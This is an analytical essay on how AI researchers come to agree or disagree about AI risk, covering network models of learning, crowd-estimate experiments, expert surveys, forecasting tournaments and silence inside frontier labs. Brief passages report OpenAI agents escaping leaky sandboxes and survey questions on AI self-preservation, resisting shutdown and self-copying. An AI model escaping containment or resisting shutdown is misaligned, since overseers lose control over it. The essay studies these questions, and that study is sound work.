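Researchers also learn from one another's results. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal built a model of this in the 1990s, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later used it to study scientists. Crucially, people in the model only test ideas they consider promising.

Suppose Dana, Emil, Farah and George are trying to catch AI models that deceive their users. The standard method is known to work half the time. They know that a new method works either 60% or 40% of the time, but not which. The true rate is 60%. All four start out 55% confident that the new method is better. In each round, each of them uses the method they favour on ten models, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and their contacts' results. Every success with the new method multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5.

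In the first round, Dana is unlucky and the new method works only three times out of ten. A run that bad or worse happens about 5% of the time. The others get five out of ten, which is no evidence either way.

If all four share their results, everyone's confidence falls to 19% and they all go back to the standard method. Nobody tests the new method again, so they never learn that it was better.

Now suppose they only talk along a line: Dana to Emil, Emil to Farah, and Farah to George. Only Dana and Emil hear about the bad run, so Farah and George keep using the new method. Suppose it works six times out of ten in every later round, which is its average rate. After the second round, Farah and George are 86% confident, and Emil has recovered to 35%. After the third round, Emil is back at 55% and starts using the new method again. Dana, who hears only from Emil, does the same two rounds later.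 The better method survived because word of the bad run spread slowly enough for Farah and George to keep testing it.

Zollman found the same pattern in computer simulations. Groups of scientists with fewer ties between members were more likely to eventually reach the right answer, but they took longer. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect. It seems to be a reason to keep some researchers apart, so that an unpopular hypothesis is tested fairly.

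Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that the benefit was not robust. It appears only for "hard" problems (a term from a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?*, 2020), where it is difficult to tell from the results which option is better.

The example above is hard in this sense. With ten tests each, the pooled results would lead all four to reject the better method in the first round about 7% of the time. With 100 tests each, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times, leaving almost no such errors for isolation to prevent. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, Rosenstock and colleagues called cutting ties "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities, because people usually can't tell in advance whether a problem falls in the narrow range where it helps.

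The Zollman effect may partly explain how worry about AI survived before 2015, when a small circle with few ties to mainstream computer science kept working on the subject. However, the circle had hardly any experiments to run, and isolation preserves a bad hypothesis as well as a good one when there are no results that could refute it.

The model fits better when the question is which safety techniques work, because researchers can test those repeatedly. Frontier laboratories have reduced communication between researchers on this question by restricting what their staff publish. Rosenstock and colleagues' results weaken any defence of these restrictions as a way to preserve different approaches.

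### Distrust and lasting camps

In the models so far, everyone takes everyone else's results at face value. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes only this assumption, so that people trust evidence less when it comes from someone who disagrees with them. This isn't obviously irrational, since a colleague who is wrong about the main question may well be careless about other things too.

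In one form of the model, people change their minds by only a fraction of the amount they would if they fully trusted the other person. The fraction is 1 − *m* × *d*, where *d* is the gap between the two people's levels of confidence and *m* sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. Once *m* × *d* reaches 1, they ignore the other person altogether. If *m* is 2, this happens at a gap of 50 percentage points.

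In the line of four after Dana's bad run, with *m* set to 2, Dana and Emil are at 19%, while Farah and George are at 55%. Farah now gets six successes out of ten. With full trust, this would have lifted Emil to 35%, but the gap between them is 36 points, so he takes in less than a third of the change and only reaches 24%. Farah, who trusts George completely, has risen to 86%. The gap is now 62 points, and Emil stops listening to her. Farah and George will become almost certain of the new method, and Dana and Emil will never use it again.

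The two camps persist because only people who believe in the new method produce evidence about it, and the doubters don't trust them. Farah could publish a hundred more successful tests without changing Emil's view at all. Something similar may happen when a safety team reports an alarming result. Colleagues who think the team is prone to alarm will discount it, and they are unlikely to run such experiments themselves.

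People can also split into camps because they want to fit in. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), a corrected version of an earlier paper, agents prefer to act as their neighbours do, other things being equal. Stable polarisation is again possible, and conformity generally makes it harder for the group to reach an accurate consensus. One reason is that if Emil secretly favours the new method but uses the standard one because Dana does, Dana gets no results on the new method from him.

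The distrust model is weak because people in it decide whom to trust from a single disagreement. Longtime colleagues have other reasons to trust each other. For example, they may have seen each other be right on many other questions.

### What happens when people see each other's guesses

Experimenters have tested whether contact helps or harms on questions with known answers. The best-known experiments appear to contradict each other.

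Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006, and made five successive guesses for each. They saw no one else's guesses on two of the questions, the group's average after each round on another two, and every individual guess on the last two. They were paid for guessing close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

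When students could see each other's guesses, the guesses converged strongly and the students became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The guesses also tended to shift so that the true answer lay closer to the edge of their range than to the middle.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), gives the details. The team recruited 1,360 people online to guess quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. They put most of them into networks of 40, where participants saw the average guess of their contacts and revised their own twice. The rest formed a control group who saw nobody else's guesses. In half the networks everyone had the same number of contacts,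 while in the other half one central person had far more than anyone else.

In the equal networks, the spread of guesses shrank by 43%, much as it had in Zurich. But the average person's error also fell by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. DeGroot averaging among people with equal influence would have left the mean where it was. The mean improved because people with better first guesses tended to change them less, which gave them more influence. This held even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's guess was from their contacts' guesses. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's guess, becoming more accurate if that guess lay in the direction of the truth and less accurate if it didn't.

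One reason for the different conclusions is that harm to the group and harm to its members are separate things. Both teams use an identity called the diversity prediction theorem, in which all the errors are squared:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose the true chance of catastrophe in the example of A, B and C were 20%. They started at 2%, 10% and 40% and all settled at 15.5%. Contact moved each of them closer to the truth but moved their average further away, from 17.3% to 15.5%. By the same identity, if diversity fell in Zurich and collective error hardly changed, the individual students must have become more accurate on average. A later reanalysis of the data, which Becker cites, found that they had.

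The experiments also differ in statistical power. Becker calibrated DeGroot's model on data from earlier studies and concluded that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement he would expect. Lorenz and colleagues had noticed a slight fall in collective error, especially when students saw the group's average, but attributed it to a quirk of their questions. The true number of murders, for example, was 198. Most students guessed too low, with a median of 170, but a few wild guesses pulled the average first guess up to 838. Students who saw an average like that tended to raise their guesses, which happened to be the right direction.

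The quirk probably doesn't explain all of Becker and colleagues' result, since seven of their 13 trials used percentage questions, where the guesses were not lopsided in this way, but it does mean that the starting guesses matter. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect depends on how centralised the network is in combination with how the first guesses are distributed, so nobody can predict it from the shape of the network alone.

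So the papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Both teams found that contact brings people into agreement much faster than it makes them accurate. The later work also doesn't challenge Lorenz and colleagues' finding about confidence, which is the most worrying one for AI developers because they may take growing agreement with their colleagues as evidence that they are right.

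It is less clear whether the encouraging results apply to AI researchers. Participants in both experiments exchanged estimates anonymously, while AI researchers mostly know whom they are disagreeing with. Becker describes a 1955 experiment in which people conformed less when they answered anonymously. But researchers can also give reasons, as forecasters do in structured debates, and Becker cites a 2018 study in which small groups that talked produced better estimates than large crowds of people who didn't.

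The mechanism behind the improvement is harder to apply to AI risk. People can often tell whether they are good at guessing what is on a plate because they have seen many plates. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes, so a researcher who won't move from an estimate of 1% or 90% may just be stubborn.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, after decades as close colleagues. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the late 1980s and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. The three still disagree about the risk from AI, which suggests that contact among experts does not reliably produce agreement.

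Their public positions moved sharply apart in 2023. Hinton retired from Google that spring so he could speak more freely. At a conference a few days later, covered in TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*, he explained that he had recently changed his mind about how well the systems he had spent his life studying could reason. He feared that they would learn how to manipulate people by reading everything people had ever written, and he was not sure there was a solution.

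Bengio had warned for years about nearer-term risks such as job losses and automated weapons. He now said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns about chatbots and related technology. He thought they differed mainly in temperament, since Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he himself was more of an optimist.

LeCun has not followed them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published in *Fortune* on October 1, he told Forlini (2026) that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. She describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

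DeGroot averaging explains this case poorly. It allows for a stubborn LeCun who keeps his view while others move. But if the three held closer views before 2023, as their public statements suggest, averaging among themselves could not have driven them apart. The influence came from outside the group, and Hinton's account attributes it to the performance of the chatbots.

A cascade doesn't fit much better. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development in March 2023, several weeks before Hinton left Google, so he can't have been copying Hinton's public stand, though the two may have talked in private. By that summer, LeCun had seen both of his fellow prizewinners publicly take the same side. In the model, the third person ignores his own evidence at this point and copies the other two, but LeCun knew their reasons, had plenty of his own, and still disagreed.

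The distrust model comes closest to fitting LeCun, though it mainly describes his view of other people. He told Forlini that many people who work in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He thinks effective altruists at AI labs suffer from "paranoia", and he called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "completely deluded". Someone who believes this has little reason to change his estimate of risk because of an alarming report from Anthropic.

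Yet these remarks were not about Hinton or Bengio, and distrust of Anthropic can't explain why two old friends failed to persuade him. When LeCun did tell the public to ignore them, he was questioning their expertise on jobs, along with his own. In an April 2026 post quoted in Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei 'deluded'*, he wrote that nobody should listen to Amodei, Sam Altman, "Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", and that people should ask labour economists instead.

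Their employers are another possible explanation. Bengio was the only one of the three who never took a job at a technology giant. Hinton spoke out after leaving Google, and LeCun was at Meta. Hinton's reason for retiring suggests that his job had affected what he said publicly, but it doesn't show that the job had affected his private belief, which he said had changed only recently. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not used his position there to speak out about the harms AI was already causing. LeCun has since left Meta without becoming more worried, though he now has his own AI company, AMI Labs.

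All of this relies on what three famous people have told journalists, but LeCun's response to new evidence is still useful. Asked about the escape of OpenAI's agents, he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed leaky sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain the agents) and laboratories that don't understand cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had complained about the laboratories' grasp of cybersecurity that same week. The researcher cited this weakness as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm to the world, while LeCun cited it as a reason such incidents are "totally preventable".

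## What surveys and structured debates show

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun get most of the attention. The best evidence on what less famous researchers think is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at the top AI venues. The paper reports its fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024.

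### The AI Impacts survey

According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. About 10%, or 2,052 people, replied. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

The best-known question is how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey. In 2024, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. AI Impacts used three versions of the question, which together received 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. Of these answers, 51% were 10% or higher, and 26% were 25% or higher.

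In 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. So a journalist could write that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled in a year or that it had hardly changed.

### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 75%. Their mean is 18.2% and their median is 10%, close to the results of the real survey from December 2024. Their quartiles, 1% and 25%, match the ones Hanania gives for that survey in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A quarter of the real respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

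The three most worried of the ten respondents account for 77% of the mean. If the highest estimate fell from 75% to 25%, the mean would fall to 13.2% and the median would stay at 10%. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who has to act on the risk and considers every respondent equally likely to be right, since that person shouldn't ignore the 75% estimate.

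The median can also exaggerate a change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10%. Only 51% of the answers in 2024 were 10% or higher. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%, and probably still 5%.

Hanania concludes from the quartiles that the field "can't agree on anything", which is roughly right about the size of the risk. But about half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to one of the worst outcomes imaginable, so there is clearly no consensus that the danger is negligible.

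### Who answered, and what the question did to the answers

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, Paul Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. On that assumption, the 51% of 2024 respondents who gave at least a 10% chance would represent about 26% of the people invited. The median would fall, but about a quarter of the field would still see a substantial risk.

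In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. Self-selection can make a large difference. When the audience at a public Harvard event on AI existential risk answered nearly the same question before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%.

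Critics also object that the question's framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two different questions about such outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of the four question variants and 10% for the other.

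This consistency is informative because small changes in wording can greatly affect respondents' answers. In 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. A similar change in wording in 2023 moved the median by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

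But all four variants of the risk question mention extinction or something like it, so they can't show what researchers would say unprompted. Portfolio cites a study by O'Donovan and colleagues in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The study's response rate was even lower, at 4% according to AI Impacts. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about fake videos.

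Many researchers seem to worry more about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as fake videos, than about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% said the first deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for the second.

### Agreement on research, disagreement on speed

The respondents agreed much more about safety research than about the size of the risk, and 72% wanted more safety research. They were evenly split on how fast AI should develop. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

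These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the escape of OpenAI's agents. Newer polls may show more support for slowing down, but they are much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. He is probably describing the same poll and combining the people who wanted to slow down with those who wanted to stop.

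Experts also disagree about which risks to prioritize. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants rate risks anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. When the experts picked their top three concerns from 24 risks, the study found "dispersion rather than consensus". The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was in the top three for 26.8% of experts, compared with the 12.5% expected from random picking.

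The same experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. That threshold helps explain why these results sound far more alarming than those from AI Impacts.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Some researchers may be unconcerned about AI risk because they have never come across the arguments for worrying about it. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers among them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme he had taken part in.

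Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The table shows how strongly each professional group agreed with some of his statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

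| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ most over whether the risks are overstated. They also differ widely over whether people can always turn the systems off, but much less over whether the systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The groups are looser than their labels suggest. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both.

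The safety column is based on very few people. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which would mean eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry.

Field then compared these beliefs with how well people knew certain terms. One was "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on is useful to systems with very different goals. The better people knew that term, the less they tended to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

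(Field's abstract makes researchers sound more ignorant than they were. It says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is the share who knew it fairly well or better. By his own table, 37% knew at least a little about it.)

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But worry could equally lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary.

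The link between knowing the term and being worried could also come from mixing two groups. Suppose that learning the term changes nobody's mind. Of 80 ordinary researchers, 20 know the term, and 40% are worried whether they know it or not. Now add eight safety researchers who all know the term and are all worried. In the combined sample, 57% of those who know the term are worried (16 of 28), compared with 40% of those who don't (24 of 60).

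In Field's data, the most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. That unfamiliarity could explain their fear just as well as unfamiliarity with safety research could explain why sceptics are calm.

The survey did include an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested less than five minutes of reading, which is far less exposure than someone gets from a year among safety researchers.

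### Disagreement among people who know the arguments

The *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, which the safety non-profit FAR AI published in 2024, suggest that even safety researchers don't mostly agree with each other, which is evidence against unfamiliarity being the main cause of disagreement. Many of the 17 experts gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a misaligned AI taking over. But the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected and thought the field was more split than outsiders would guess. The experts also differed on what their own movement had got wrong, with some criticising its support for the leading AI companies and others its calls for a pause.

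The interviews covered 17 hand-picked people, so they can show that a disagreement exists but not how common it is. A February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, all about to attend the same meeting, gives a rough idea of the spread. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. They were much more worried than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, but the wide gap between their mean and median suggests that they were far from unanimous.

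### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, gave experts much more time to persuade each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and most of those in the tournament had no special knowledge of these threats.

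1. Participants first made forecasts on their own.
2. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, in which the two groups argued with each other.
4. Finally, each team read another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts again.

Although participants could win money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, few changed their minds much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. IDM gives the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent", which is only the experts' median.

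One possible explanation for the gap is that participants didn't engage deeply enough. They had dozens of questions to answer, many of them not about AI. Selection probably also contributed, since people who think a threat is tiny rarely make a career of studying it.

The institute tested the first explanation in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, questioned experts and debated a single subject, and many spent dozens of hours on it. They had to forecast whether an existential catastrophe would occur by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

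| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Averaging their opinions would have brought both sides to about 12.5%, but they stayed far apart, and the concerned side's final odds were still about 200 times higher than the sceptics'. Both sides did move. The concerned side's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth. Odds give a fairer picture of these changes than percentage points, which make nearly all the movement appear to come from the concerned side.

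The institute concluded that lack of engagement or understanding was probably not the main reason the two sides disagreed. It also looked for a crux, a question whose answer would bring them closer together. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how likely they would then consider the catastrophe. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

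The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen long after 2030, such as how quickly AI would surpass people and how well societies would adapt, and less about the next few years. They also had different ideas about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before they would expect a disaster, because predictions of disaster rarely come true. The concerned side was more willing to follow an argument about a technology with no precedent.

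The two sides gave similar estimates when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned side 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time. These effects included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. Some of the dispute about catastrophe by 2100 is therefore about timing and how bad the outcome would be.

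The study included only 22 people, too few to show much about how common each view is, and most of its sceptics were not AI researchers. But it is strong evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree.

### What forecasters have learned since

In 2025, after some of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved, the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that level in July 2025. The experts' forecasts about AI were closer, but neither group was clearly more accurate across all subjects. People who predicted the short-term questions well were no more or less worried about extinction than other participants, so the results don't show which side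 to believe about that risk.

Superforecasters have since become more impressed by AI. In a spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If superforecasters still consider extinction unlikely, then expecting slower progress than the experts do is not the reason.

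The panel's results also need careful reading. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of the scenario itself. It corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The two figures can differ because a person who thinks the scenario is likely might still expect few colleagues to recognise it.

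### Measuring agreement without asking anyone

In 2010, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to detect consensus from citations alone. While scientists dispute a claim, each camp mostly cites its own papers, but once they settle it, everyone draws on the same work. Shwed and Bearman tracked this change using modularity, which in simplified form is the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share that would do so if people cited at random.

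Modularity is the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share expected by chance. With two camps of equal size, chance alone would keep half of citations within a camp. If 90% stay within a camp, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the figure drops to 55%, modularity is 0.05 and the division has almost gone. A computer identifies the camps by finding groups of papers that cite each other heavily, so nobody has to read the papers or decide who is an expert. Large networks tend to have higher modularity, so Shwed and Bearman also corrected for size. They found that divisions in the citation networks faded as scientists came to accept that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not.

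The method avoids low response rates and leading questions, but it would be hard to apply to AI risk. Researchers who think the subject is silly probably won't write about it, so the literature could look united because the sceptics are missing. Researchers can cluster by subject rather than opinion, as safety and ethics researchers did in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data. Citations also cover only published work, and the frontier laboratories are publishing less and less.

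### The people nobody has surveyed well

Staff at the frontier laboratories are largely missing from the surveys too. AI Impacts found its respondents through their publications, which Portfolio says probably left these companies' researchers under-represented. Field included about 14 people from industry and did not break them down by employer.

The nearest substitute is a series of video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the non-profit Palisade Research released in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). A current DeepMind researcher put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving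 systems despite safety risk*).

Palisade says that its 12 participants are not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Only one participant had worked at Anthropic, and he had left.

A better survey would draw a random sample from every team at each company, including the many engineers who have never signed a statement or said anything about risk. The companies have the staff lists to do this, but employees would have to trust that their managers would never see their answers.

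## Silence, dissent and resignation inside the laboratories

Staff at the frontier laboratories can lose money or their careers by speaking frankly about risk. Some keep quiet, which can mislead colleagues as well as outsiders about what they believe. Social scientists describe this using the concepts of preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views under social pressure, and pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others believe.

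### Hidden views and misread colleagues

*Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, is about preference falsification. People falsify a preference when they state a view they do not hold, or hide one they do hold, because of social or professional pressure. Praising a bad dinner is an example. Another is Marta's remark on the conference panel that good engineering will solve the problems, when she privately thinks there is a one in five chance of losing control.

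Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. Suppose seven people on a team of ten are worried about AI risk, but all ten talk as if they were relaxed. Each worried person knows only of their own worry and concludes that the other nine are calm. Because the seven have falsified their preferences, everyone on the team underestimates how many members are worried.

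People can falsify their preferences without misjudging what their colleagues think, and the reverse is also possible. If everyone at a company praises the chief executive's plan and everyone knows that nobody likes it, they are falsifying their preferences but fooling no one. A team whose members are all honest can still misjudge what most of them think, for example if its two most talkative members hold unusual views.

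The remedies differ too. An anonymous poll would immediately correct the team's mistaken beliefs about what its members think. It would do much less for someone who keeps quiet because of a contract, since the contract still applies after the results come out.

Kuran argued that if people hide a view partly because others hide it, many of them may reveal it within weeks once a few have spoken. He thought this was why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. People in a laboratory where everybody sounds relaxed could start voicing concern just as suddenly, without anyone having become more worried.

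Employees can also feel pressure to seem worried. At a company whose founders left another one over safety, an engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly may hide that as carefully as Marta hides her fear. So an employee who stays silent may not be secretly alarmed.

### What researchers guessed about one another

The clearest measurement of pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about 30 statements, then guessed what share of active researchers in the field would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%.

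The results cover only the 327 people, of the 480 who completed the survey, who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They make up about 5% of everyone who met that condition. The table shows four of the largest gaps and, for comparison, one accurate guess.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
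| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. A researcher who doubted that bigger models would solve everything could easily have felt outnumbered, although five in six respondents who took a side shared that doubt.

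However, in all four of the large gaps, the average guess was closer to 50% than the true figure was. People who don't know what their colleagues think will probably guess near the middle, which is accurate only when the field is about evenly split, so some of the gap may reflect uncertainty. Better evidence of misperception comes from questions on which the field was evenly split but people guessed that it wasn't. For example, half the respondents thought that most research on explainable models was on the wrong track, while the average guess was 36%. The people who felt completely sure of their guesses had the largest average error.

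The survey can't show why people guessed wrong, but they could have done so even if nobody lied. Michael and colleagues point out that researchers mix with people like themselves and that prominent or controversial voices reach the most people on social media. If that explains the wrong guesses, they reflect pluralistic ignorance without much preference falsification.

Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some objected that the comparison was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so the share with serious worries was probably higher. Many of those who thought such a catastrophe plausible still expected NLP research to do more good than harm in future, and they made up 23% of all respondents.

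The respondents also seemed to know that the subject divided them. Fifty-eight percent agreed that artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents guessed that opinion would be about as split as it was. This is some evidence against a large hidden majority on either side, though someone who knew nothing about the field's views could have come close by guessing an even split.

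Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise inside the frontier laboratories. The Forecasting Research Institute posed a question of similar form, but it asked its panel of experts to predict how many of them will say in 2030 that AI progress is "rapid".

### The 82% who kept quiet

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% fear of losing equity (shares or options in their company). Movchan Agency conducted the survey and published the results on its own blog.

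The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, but the headlines described the result as silence about safety. The 82% would include someone who failed to mention that a demonstration made the product look better than it was. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

Workers who usually speak up can also easily count as having stayed silent at least once. Suppose every worker has had ten such concerns, with a one-in-six chance of keeping quiet about each. Then 84% would have stayed silent at least once and 52% more than once, which is close to the agency's figures.

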